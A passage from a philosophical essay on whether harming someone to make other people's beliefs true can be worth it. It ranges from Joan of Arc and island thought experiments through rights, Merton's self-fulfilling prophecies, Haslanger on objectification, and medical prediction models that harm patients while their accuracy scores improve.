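Pummer finds such limits implausible even within one life, because they would imply that the difference between 500 units and 20 million hardly matters while the difference between 5 and 200 matters a great deal. The limits also don't stop the total across lives from growing, because each life has its own limit and there is a new class of children every year who have never heard of Joan.

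A limit on the total for everybody would stop it, but a girl who read about Joan would then gain less because strangers had read about Joan first. The essay makes a similar objection to limiting how much good one person can do for all her friends. Under such a limit, you would need to know how many friends she already had to know how much her friendship would be worth to you.

### Knowledge against agony

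According to the essay, some amount of pleasure could make up for burning to death. If no amount of knowledge could, as one might think, then that amount of pleasure is worth more than all the knowledge anyone could ever have. People who put knowledge on the list of goods would hardly want to accept that.

They could reply that no amount of pleasure would make up for it either. In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) sets out an argument that no amount of well-being can compensate for suffering beyond a certain depth. The argument relies partly on the premise that some terrible lives are worse than any number of lives that are only slightly bad. The essay's author disagrees and thinks that enough small pains are as bad as the worst agony. He or she adds that if nothing could compensate for extreme suffering, we ought to welcome the end of life on earth, since some extreme suffering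 is certain as long as life continues.

*against negative utilitarianism* gives another reason for doubt. It seems better to take one unit of happiness from one person if that gives another person an astronomical amount. If a gain of that size can outweigh a lost unit of happiness, it seems arbitrary to say that it could never outweigh a headache. The argument is more convincing about headaches than about burning, but it makes it harder to defend a line between them.

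Pummer explains why it is hard to draw such a line. Suppose that once a life without pleasure contains a certain amount of pain, no amount of knowledge can raise it above a certain level, but with slightly less pain, enough knowledge can raise it as high as you like. A tiny increase in pain then makes an unlimited difference. Similarly, if Joan's pain were just below the line, enough schoolchildren could outweigh it, but if it were just above, no number could. Calling the line vague may not help, because on two well-known theories of vagueness there is still a line somewhere. On one theory, nobody can know where it is, and on the other, there is no definite answer as to where it is.

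So a list theorist can protect Joan by ranking agony above knowledge, but has to accept either a sharp line or an unusual theory of vagueness. This ranking doesn't help with milder harms. Suppose a statesman ends a civil war by fasting for ten hours, though he could have secretly eaten a sandwich, and children learn about the fast for centuries. Since the fact is important and the harm is small, it doesn't seem absurd to say it was better that he didn't eat, though we might think so only because he had promised to fast.

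### Burning her for the historians' sake

A commenter on the essay objected that the two histories differ in more than Joan's fate, because people would have come to their beliefs in different ways. The author answered that people would have the same evidence in both. The commenter replied that the histories would still differ in how that evidence came about, because an execution and a conspiracy can't produce it by the same process.

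The commenter is right, but this strengthens the challenge to objective-list theory. On Hurka's illustrative figures, each believer has 15 units of value if people saw Joan burn and their reports reached the historians, but only 5 if she escaped. Her burning therefore adds 10 units for each believer, whereas it would add only 5 without the connection between fact and evidence.

The difference helps much more if somebody burns her to make people right. Suppose she has escaped and everyone thinks she is dead, but an arranger finds her living quietly in a village and burns her in secret. It is now true that Joan of Arc burned to death, though not on the date in the textbooks. The believers' evidence still comes from the faked execution, so the direction of fit is wrong. Each of them gains 5 on Hurka's figures, for truth alone. On Pritchard's theory none of them knows that she burned, so they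 gain nothing on a list that contains knowledge but not true belief, and N × v is zero for any number of believers.

Even if Joan burns on the right day, the historians may not know that she did. Suppose her friends have arranged an escape and a convincing fake execution, and she refuses to go only because historians would otherwise be mistaken. If she had changed her mind, they would have had the same evidence and been wrong. Their belief could easily have been false, so on any theory that requires knowledge to be safe, they don't know that she burned. The same problem arises with the hungry man, because his historians will think he went hungry whatever he does. It doesn't arise with the real execution if, as we normally assume, nobody came close to faking it.

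So the challenge is stronger as a comparison of two finished histories than as advice to someone who can still choose between them, but it still has some force as advice. Spectators who watch the execution learn about it from the event itself, even if someone staged it for their benefit. And someone who agrees with Hawkins that true belief is enough can still count the full v for every believer.

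But a person who can still choose can usually do something else, which is to tell the believers the truth. If u is what each of them would gain from being told, harming someone to make them right is better only when

N × (v − u) > h

Being told normally gives people knowledge, so u is at least as large as v, and the left side is zero or less however many believers there are. The essay avoids this by supposing that nobody ever finds out. Joan's friends would have had to keep the secret while she was in danger, but they could have left a sealed letter for the historians to open after she died of old age.

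### A person as material

Suppose everyone on an island wrongly believes that the local pianist has gone deaf. Deafening her to make their belief true would be terrible, and the number of people who believe it doesn't seem to change that.

Part of what is wrong is that the arranger uses the pianist as a means of making other people's beliefs true. Builders who wake the neighbours can look for a quieter drill without making the bridge any worse. The arranger can't reduce the harm in this way, because the harm is what makes the belief true. If people believe the pianist hears nothing, they will still be slightly wrong if she keeps some hearing.

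A right can forbid this no matter how many people would benefit. Dworkin, in *Is There a Right to Pornography?*, describes rights as trumps, meaning that officials must not violate someone's right, even when doing so really would benefit the community overall. He is writing about governments, but it would be strange if a private person were free to deafen the pianist when a government official was not.

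In *All My Writings On Utilitarianism*, Bentham's bulldog argues that rights lead to absurd results with large numbers. In one example, aliens face horrific torture that gets slightly milder each time they secretly grab a human leg and stops at 100 million legs. If every grab violates a right, enough grabs would supposedly outweigh the torture, so the aliens ought to suffer it. This is a good objection to treating rights violations as small evils that add up, but it has much less bearing on the pianist's case. Someone can think that a right not to be deafened overrides the islanders' interest in being correct without thinking that a right not to have one's leg touched overrides everything.

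Rights can also protect her without being trumps. In *Dworkin's Theory of Rights in the Age of Proportionality*, Möller contrasts Dworkin's view with the dominant approach, which permits interfering with a right when the interference is proportionate to the aim. That approach could let the aliens grab the legs, but it would hardly let anyone deafen a pianist to make her neighbours' beliefs more accurate.

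Rights settle what people may do to Joan or to the pianist, but not whether to be glad if it turns out that Joan escaped, which is the question the essay began with. To answer it, a list theorist still needs to compare losses one at a time, rank agony above knowledge, or argue that v is too small.

### Opinions about other people's lives

Dworkin also argues that some wishes shouldn't count at all. BLTC Research's *Preference* explains his distinction between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. Dworkin would ignore external preferences, to avoid double counting. In his example, many people love Sarah and want her preferences to count twice as much as anyone else's. If a government that tries to satisfy as many preferences as possible counts their preference about Sarah, she gets much more than she otherwise would, although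 the rules treat everyone alike.

He thinks it would also contradict itself. Suppose a Nazi wants Jews to have fewer of their preferences satisfied because of who they are. The utilitarian case for satisfying preferences rests on the idea that everyone's preferences count equally. A utilitarian therefore has to oppose the Nazi's preference and can't also try to satisfy it.

Making people's beliefs about others come true looks rather similar. Everyone on the island has an opinion about the pianist's hearing, and hers is only one of them. If an arranger gives weight to people being right, her neighbours' opinions can decide what happens to her.

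But people can believe something without wanting it to be true. Most people who believe that Joan burned wish she hadn't, and the pianist's neighbours may be very sorry for her. Their belief that she is deaf also doesn't imply that she matters less than anyone else, so a utilitarian could count its being true as a benefit without contradiction. The belief that newcomers *deserve* less than other people would imply that they matter less, but no arranger can make that belief true by taking away their spades.

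Dworkin's argument comes closer to fitting cases where dislike has helped to produce the belief. He suspects that people's objections to pornography in the street mix taste with moral condemnation too thoroughly to separate. He favours a rule that nobody should suffer serious damage from a legal restraint that only such mixed preferences could justify. A similar rule might protect the newcomers, if the islanders think them unreliable partly out of dislike. It wouldn't protect the pianist, whose neighbours have made an honest mistake, so she needs a right not to be deafened whatever anyone's reasons are.

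### Consent and compensation

Consent would remove much of the objection to using someone. The hungry man can go without food for the historians if he likes, and they have no complaint if he eats. But some beliefs are hard to make true with the person's consent. If the arranger offers a newcomer a full week's wages to turn up late every morning and she accepts, she is keeping a bargain by being late, which is what reliable people do. Joan couldn't fully match what people believe about her by volunteering, because they believe that a court executed her against her will.

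The newcomer's consent also depends on what else she could have done. If the arranger has already made sure that nobody will give her steady work, accepting the offer doesn't show that she is content with it.

If the believers gain more than the victim loses, they could in theory compensate her and still be better off. In the example with 300 million believers, each could give up 0.004 of the 0.01 they gain, for a total of 1.2 million units against Joan's loss of a million. But Joan would be dead, so she could not be compensated. The pianist would be alive to receive the money, but nobody could ask her neighbours for it without telling them that she can hear. They would then stop believing that she was deaf, so changing the world to match that belief would no longer benefit them.

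The arranger would therefore have to pay, but paying can also defeat the purpose. The arranger could pay 25 a week to a newcomer who loses that much because she gets only odd days. If she spends the first payment on a spade, she may start turning up on time.

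## People made to match what others believe about them

Even without an arranger, the farmers' low opinion of the newcomers is enough to keep the newcomers turning up late. In that case the farmers just don't want to hire bad workers, and nobody is trying to make a belief true.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). He meant a false belief about a situation that becomes true because it changes how people act. His most familiar example is an imaginary bank in 1932. The bank is sound, but a rumour spreads that it is failing, depositors rush to withdraw their money, and within two days it has failed. By contrast, astronomers' predictions about Halley's comet do not affect its orbit.

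Most of the essay is about race in the United States. Many white trade unionists wanted to keep Black workers out of their unions because, they said, Black workers broke strikes and accepted low wages. Merton agreed that thousands of Black workers had broken strikes after the First World War. But they were out of work, the unions wouldn't admit them, and employers facing a strike were offering them jobs they couldn't get otherwise. He argued that exclusion caused the strikebreaking, since Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where the unions had since admitted Black workers.

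This comparison isn't conclusive, because much else changed in American industry over those decades. But it is much better evidence than a count of strikebreakers, since Merton and the unionists could have agreed on the count.

Like the islanders, the unionists had two beliefs. They were partly right that Black workers broke strikes, and wrong that Black workers were incorrigibly opposed to unions. Merton says such prophecies produce a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite what happened as proof that he was right from the beginning.

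He also describes a prejudice that no behaviour can satisfy. When Abraham Lincoln worked late, Americans called him industrious, but when Jewish or Japanese Americans did the same, people accused them of unfair competition. If the islanders felt this way about the newcomers, a newcomer who started turning up early would only get a reputation for undercutting honest workers. Her lateness would then be more an excuse for the islanders' hostility than its cause.

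Merton had little faith in educational campaigns, partly because teachers often share the prejudices they would have to correct. He preferred to change institutions. American banks suspended operations at an average rate of 635 a year in the 1920s and 2,276 a year in the years around the 1929 crash. In the twelve years after the government introduced deposit insurance and other banking laws, the average was 28 a year. The other laws may explain part of the drop, but insurance would help because an insured depositor can believe a rumour about her bank and still leave her money there. The island could try something similar, such as a fund that repays farmers for hours lost to late workers.

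People who accept Merton's idea can still disagree about what to do. *The Political Flexibility of the Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Brandmayr, 2023) describes how both sides used it after the Supreme Court ruled against school segregation in 1954. Merton had signed a statement calling for firm and simultaneous desegregation. Florida submitted a report by another sociologist, Lewis Killian, who found that more than three-quarters of the police officers he surveyed expected violence. Killian cited Merton to argue that officers who expected to lose control would not try very hard to keep it, and the state used his report to argue for desegregating slowly. Merton's essay supports changing the institution first, and even someone who accepts Killian's point about the police could conclude that the state should give them firmer orders.

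### Why learn a trade?

Merton's self-fulfilling prophecies begin with a false belief. In 1993 the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury published a model in which employers' belief about a group can hold that group back even though the belief is accurate all along. Here is a simplified version with invented figures.

The island's boatyards want to hire carpenters, and newcomers decide whether to learn carpentry before they apply. A job is worth 100 to a newcomer. Learning costs some of them almost nothing and others almost 100, with the costs spread evenly in between. The boatyards can't see who has learned, so they set a test:

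| | Good result | Unclear result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled applicant | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Unskilled applicant | 0% | 20% | 80% |

A boatyard gains 10 from hiring a skilled carpenter and loses 30 from hiring an unskilled one, so it should hire only people who are at least 75% likely to be skilled.

Suppose the boatyards expect 80% of newcomers to be skilled. By Bayes' rule, a newcomer with an unclear result is about 92% likely to be skilled, so the boatyards hire her. Skilled newcomers always get a job, while unskilled ones get one 20% of the time. Learning is therefore worth 80, and the 80% of newcomers who can learn for less than that do so.

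Now suppose the boatyards expect only 40% to be skilled. A newcomer with an unclear result is 67% likely to be skilled, so they turn her away. Skilled newcomers get a job 40% of the time and unskilled ones never do. Learning is worth only 40, so 40% of newcomers learn. The boatyards are right again, though the newcomers have the same talents and costs as before.

The low expectation hurts the boatyards too. They make 1.6 per applicant, compared with 6.8 when they expect more. But unlike a farmer, a boatyard can't discover a mistake by trying out one newcomer in a permanent job. If it hires newcomers with unclear results, a third of them can't do carpentry, just as it thought. That would change only if newcomers heard about better chances before deciding whether to learn, and one boatyard among many can't improve those chances much.

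Coate and Loury found that affirmative action could get rid of such stereotypes, but that employers might instead meet their quotas by lowering the standard for the group they thought badly of. This can leave the group's members with even less reason to learn. In the extreme case, if the boatyards hired every newcomer whatever the test showed, newcomers would gain nothing by learning carpentry.

### Teachers' expectations

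A model like this shows that low expectations can be self-fulfilling, but it doesn't show how often they are. The most famous test was in schools. According to Brandmayr, Rosenthal and Jacobson concluded in 1968 that teachers' expectations greatly affect how well pupils do, and their work played a significant part in several lawsuits about educational equality.

In a 2005 review of 35 years of studies, the psychologists Lee Jussim and Kent Harber concluded that teachers' expectations sometimes fulfil themselves, but that the effects are typically small and may be more likely to fade than to build up. They thought that teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results mainly because the teachers are right about the pupils, though the effects might be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups.

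This is good evidence against the idea that thinking badly of people is usually enough to make them do badly. It is weaker evidence about unions and boatyards, where a low opinion can deprive someone of a job, whereas a teacher who underrates a pupil still has to teach her. Merton's examples from education are mostly about money. Mississippi was spending five times as much on the average white pupil as on the average Black pupil, while one of its politicians cited the shortage of Black doctors as proof that Black people were inferior. Similarly, the newcomers are late because they have no spades, and kinder opinions from the farmers would not help them much on their own.

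### Mistaking the effects of power for a person's nature

The legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon thinks men make a similar mistake about women. On her view, men have the power to make women submissive, and then take submissiveness to be part of women's nature. She uses "men" and "women" for social positions, not biological sexes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* quotes her warning that if we look neutrally at a reality produced in this way, "the harm that has been done will not be perceptible as harm".

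Drawing on MacKinnon's work, the philosopher Sally Haslanger suggests that a man objectifies a woman only if four conditions are met. He treats her as an object for satisfying his desires, he forces her to have some characteristic he wants her to have, he believes that she has it, and he believes that she has it by nature.

On the island, the farmers and the arranger each meet only some of the conditions for being an objectifier. The farmers think newcomers are unreliable by nature, but don't want them to be unreliable. The arranger forces the newcomers to be late, but knows that lateness isn't in their nature. An objectifier has the arranger's power, the farmers' mistaken belief, and a desire that neither the farmers nor the arranger has.

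Haslanger uses a rule she calls the norm of Assumed Objectivity to explain how someone could force a woman to be submissive and then believe that she was born that way. Part of the rule is sensible. If my ferns die whenever I don't water them, I conclude that ferns by nature need water, and I water them. More generally, the rule is to treat a genuine regularity as a result of a thing's nature and make decisions accordingly. A regularity is genuine only if it appears in normal circumstances, the observer's social position hasn't affected the observation, and the observer hasn't influenced what he is observing. The last part of the rule is to assume that every regularity one observes is genuine.

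That assumption causes most of the harm. A farmer who follows the rule sees newcomers arrive late, assumes he had nothing to do with it, decides that they are late by nature and offers them only occasional days of work. If he had checked whether he had influenced them, the rest of the rule would have required him not to treat their lateness as evidence of their nature.

Haslanger rejects the norm because it harms women and leads to false beliefs about their nature. Rae Langton, another philosopher, adds that it leads to beliefs that are true but unjustified. If men have made women submissive, the belief that women are submissive is true. But Langton thinks this belief has the wrong direction of fit, because men arranged the world to match it. Papadaki (2008), in *Women's Objectification and the Norm of Assumed Objectivity*, agrees that the norm produces false beliefs but denies that it produces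 true but unjustified ones.

There is a good case for Papadaki's conclusion. The norm is a rule for drawing conclusions from what one observes. By the time a man applies it, the women around him may already be submissive, and he believes they are because he has watched them. The islanders came to know when the boat arrived by watching it for a week, even though someone had moved its arrival time to match their belief, and it is hard to see why watching people should be different. Langton's charge fits better if the man believed women were submissive before he had any evidence, and helped make it true by acting on that belief. He would then be much like Temp with his broken thermometer, but he would not have got that earlier belief by following the norm.

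If this is right, the women's main complaint can't be that men lack evidence that women are submissive. Men might have excellent evidence of this, and the women would be no better off.

### When believing is part of the fact

Some social facts consist partly of people's beliefs. Haslanger (2007), in *But Mom, Crop-Tops Are Cute!*, imagines a girl of about twelve who wants to wear a top that shows her midriff, because everyone knows that girls who wear track suits to school are dorks. Her parents tell her that she won't be a dork in a track suit. But the pupils decide who counts as a dork at their school, so the daughter seems to be right. Haslanger's puzzle is that the girl should believe that girls in track suits are dorks because it is true, but she should not believe it because believing it helps to make it true, and it would be better if it weren't.

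One reply is that she should believe it for the sake of accuracy but shouldn't for the sake of the other girls. Haslanger thinks this reply has some merit but isn't enough. People can't usually change their beliefs at will. If her parents threatened to halve her allowance for believing it, the girl could do little except look for reasons to change her mind or lie about what she thought. The distinction between cute girls and dorks also seems misleading, unlike the distinction between girls who are on the track team and girls who aren't.

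The newcomers' case is easier than the school's, where thinking of a girl as a dork is already part of treating her as one. Arriving an hour after work starts is late whatever anyone thinks. A farmer can therefore accurately believe that a newcomer has been late all month and still be decent enough to lend her a spade.

Deafness falls somewhere in between. Mertens argues in *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) that when most people regard deafness as a defect that needs treatment, fewer people sign and schools for deaf children may close. Deafness then becomes more of a disability than it was, partly because of what hearing people think and partly because deaf people have fewer people to talk to. On Martha's Vineyard, which had a substantial deaf population, people widely used sign language and regarded deafness as a trait. No single family's decision about treatment causes the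 change, and Mertens doesn't say that families are wrong to choose treatment.

People sometimes also want the person they have changed to agree with them. Tarasenko-Struc (2021), in *Objectification and Domination*, discusses Sandra Bartky's description of men who harass a woman in the street. They could have enjoyed looking at her in silence, but they want her to see herself as they see her. Merton noticed that minorities sometimes adopt the majority's view of them. He mentions Jewish spokesmen who publicly worried about the number of Jewish doctors in a country that badly needed doctors. If the newcomers came to think they were unreliable by nature, they might stop mentioning the spades, and the farmers would lose their easiest way to find out the truth.

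### A prediction that improves as patients die

In medicine, the harm can be measured. Doctors often use statistical models to predict how patients will do, then decide whom to treat based on those predictions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that such a model can harm patients while still predicting well.

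In their main example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise the hospital to use less of it. The hospital decides to keep it for the patients who are likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses a tumour's growth rate to predict whether the patient will survive six months. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the hospital stops giving them radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital is now treating the patients who don't benefit and turning away those who would.

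Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these results:

| Tumour | Survivors when the hospital treats everyone | Survivors when it follows the model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60 | 60 (treated) |
| Fast-growing | 40 | 20 (untreated) |

Following the model halves survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. We can score how well the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors using a common measure, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gave a randomly chosen survivor a better outlook than a randomly chosen patient who died, counting a tie as half. A model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

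This model makes only two predictions, one for each kind of tumour. For such a model, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in their 2023 preprint, the AUC is the average of two proportions. Here these are the share of survivors whose tumours were slow-growing and the share of deaths in which the tumour was fast-growing:

AUC when the hospital treats everyone = ½ (60/100 + 60/100) = 0.60

AUC when it follows the model = ½ (60/80 + 80/120) ≈ 0.71

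Twenty more people have died, and the model looks better. If it predicted survival rates of 60% and 40%, its average squared error also falls, from 0.24 to 0.22, though the model hasn't changed.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once doctors use it, and harmful if some group of patients does worse than before. Their main theorem is about a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one, and now decides whom to treat by a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour is fast-growing. They prove that if the mix of patients stays the same, a substantial set of models in this setting are both self-fulfilling and harmful.

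The old policy was the same for everyone and the new one isn't, so exactly one group's treatment changes. Suppose the treatment helps both groups, and the hospital reserves it for patients with a good outlook. If it used to treat everyone, those with a poor outlook lose the treatment and do worse. If it used to treat no one, those with a good outlook gain the treatment and do better. Both changes widen the gap between the groups and so raise the AUC, but only the first is harmful. This holds however well the model predicted to begin with.

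One can therefore work out whether a model did harm only by combining the change in AUC with other information:

| What the model predicts | Earlier policy | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| The same | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| A bad outcome, and doctors treat those likely to have it | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
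| The same | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The last row shows the cancer example in reverse. Suppose the hospital had been treating nobody, and then used a model that predicts death to give radiotherapy to the patients with fast-growing tumours. Twenty more of them would live, but the AUC would drop from 0.71 to 0.60, so a hospital that judged the model by its AUC might abandon it.

The table relies on the theorem's assumptions, which few hospitals will meet exactly, because doctors rarely treat everyone and most models use more than one feature. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for working out afterwards whether a model did harm, when nobody evaluated it properly beforehand. But the problem doesn't seem to depend on unusual treatments. In their simulations, harmful models kept or improved their AUC even when the treatment's effects were moderate, and some improved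 it by more than 0.1.

### What calibration misses

Another common check is calibration, which means that outcomes happen as often as the model predicts. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 40% chance of surviving, 40% of them survive. The cancer model fails this check after the hospital starts using it, because only 20% of the patients with fast-growing tumours now survive.

So an attentive hospital would notice that something had changed, and might update the model with the latest records, as many experts recommend. The new model would correctly predict 20% for these patients. Its AUC would still be 0.71, and its average squared error would fall again, to 0.20. The patients with fast-growing tumours would still get no radiotherapy, and the hospital would have even less reason to think they should.

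Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in the same setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it is useless for treatment decisions. Using the model changes one group's treatment. If that group's survival still matches a prediction based on the old records, the change in treatment did not affect survival.

"Useless" is a little strong, since survival isn't all that matters. Suppose the hospital had instead stopped treating the 100 patients with slow-growing tumours. Sixty would have survived, as before, so the model would have stayed calibrated, and all 100 would have avoided the side effects of a treatment that did nothing for them. The theorem rules out only a model that stays calibrated while changing the outcome it predicts.

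### Deaths that would have happened anyway

Merton's definition covers only prophecies that start out false. Mertens thinks this leaves out an important kind of self-fulfilling prophecy. She imagines two coma patients, Avery and Blake. Tests predict a poor outcome for both, their doctors withdraw life support, and both die. Avery would have died anyway. Blake would have recovered without severe disability. Mertens counts both predictions as self-fulfilling, because doctors acted on them and the patients died as a result, but only the prediction about Blake changed the outcome.

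She includes Avery's case because, in practice, nobody can tell it from Blake's. The same is true of the cancer patients. Eighty of those with fast-growing tumours die without treatment. If radiotherapy never shortens anyone's life, 60 of them would have died even with it and the other 20 would have lived. Nobody can tell from the records which 20, because all 80 show a prediction of a poor outcome followed by a death.

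Doctors usually learn from mistakes they can see, such as when a patient has an allergic reaction to a drug. They see no such sign of a mistake in Blake's death, so Mertens concludes that accuracy can't serve as quality control where predictions may fulfil themselves. Occasionally a mistake does show, as when a patient starts breathing unaided after doctors remove the ventilator. Mertens also points out that awareness doesn't solve the problem. Many intensive-care doctors know that they may be bringing about what they predict, but they have to decide quickly, and continuing treatment can also harm the patient and others who need the bed.

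A prediction can also stay in use after the facts that supported it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* discusses a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. Suppose a hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival, and a model puts people who have had stem-cell transplants below that. If the machines then improve, these patients might do well on them, but the hospital won't find out because it never offers them the treatment.

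### Comparing outcomes under different treatment

The unionists, the boatyards and the hospital could all have checked their beliefs against the facts and found them largely true. But even a more careful check would not have revealed the harm, because it would only compare their beliefs with what happened. The harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened if they had treated people differently.

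Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly chooses which doctors can use the model. In the cancer example, about 40% of patients would survive under doctors who followed the model, compared with 50% under the others. A trial would need roughly 390 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and more if each doctor's patients tended to have similar outcomes. The trial would not show which of the patients who died would otherwise have lived, but the hospital could stop using the model without knowing that.

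The hospital could also build a better model, one that predicts each patient's survival with and without treatment. Predicted survival would be 60% either way for slow-growing tumours, but 40% with treatment and 20% without it for fast-growing ones, so it would be obvious that the radiotherapy should go to patients with fast-growing tumours. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that affect what they predict, describes a similar proposal to design medical models to improve patients' health instead of only predicting it. But the hospital could not have built such a model from its own records, because it had always treated everyone and had no data on untreated patients.

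Some comparisons are possible without a trial. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests looking at patients whose doctors treated them despite a poor prediction, and giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions had influenced. This could help, but doctors may make exceptions for patients who seem stronger than their test results suggest, and those patients would probably do better anyway. Comparing survival before and after a hospital adopts a model has a similar weakness, because other things may change at the same time.

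Running a new trial every time someone updates a model is rarely practical. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes et al., 2026) uses data from an earlier trial to calculate upper and lower limits on how well patients would do with a new model. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one, and that predictions don't affect what they are about. The second assumption is reasonable for a model that diagnoses pneumonia from an X-ray, since the prediction doesn't change whether the patient has pneumonia. It would be a bad assumption for the cancer model, because a patient could die as a result of the hospital believing she would. The prediction would then be correct, though an incorrect one might have saved her.

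Zhang and colleagues offer a partial safeguard, a test that can disprove the first assumption but can't prove it. The assumption is false if patients in the earlier trial did better with a model that was wrong about them than with one that was right.

Comparison is hardest when everyone in a group gets the same treatment everywhere. MacKinnon, in a passage Haslanger quotes, complains that in the usual kind of research "what is not there is not considered real". No one can randomly assign women to a society in which men have no power over them. Partial changes can still be informative, as when some unions admitted Black workers. Merton also studied a housing project in Pittsburgh where half the families were Black and half were white. Only one in 25 of the white residents had expected the races to get on smoothly, and one in five had expected serious trouble. After living there, three-quarters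 of the most apprehensive said the races got along fairly well.

On the island, the farmers could draw lots and give half the newcomers steady work and a spade each. After a month or two they would have a good idea of how much of the lateness they had caused. The boatyards would have to start earlier and wait longer. They would need to promise some newcomers, before any had decided whether to learn carpentry, that an unclear test result would be good enough, and then see how many more of them learned.
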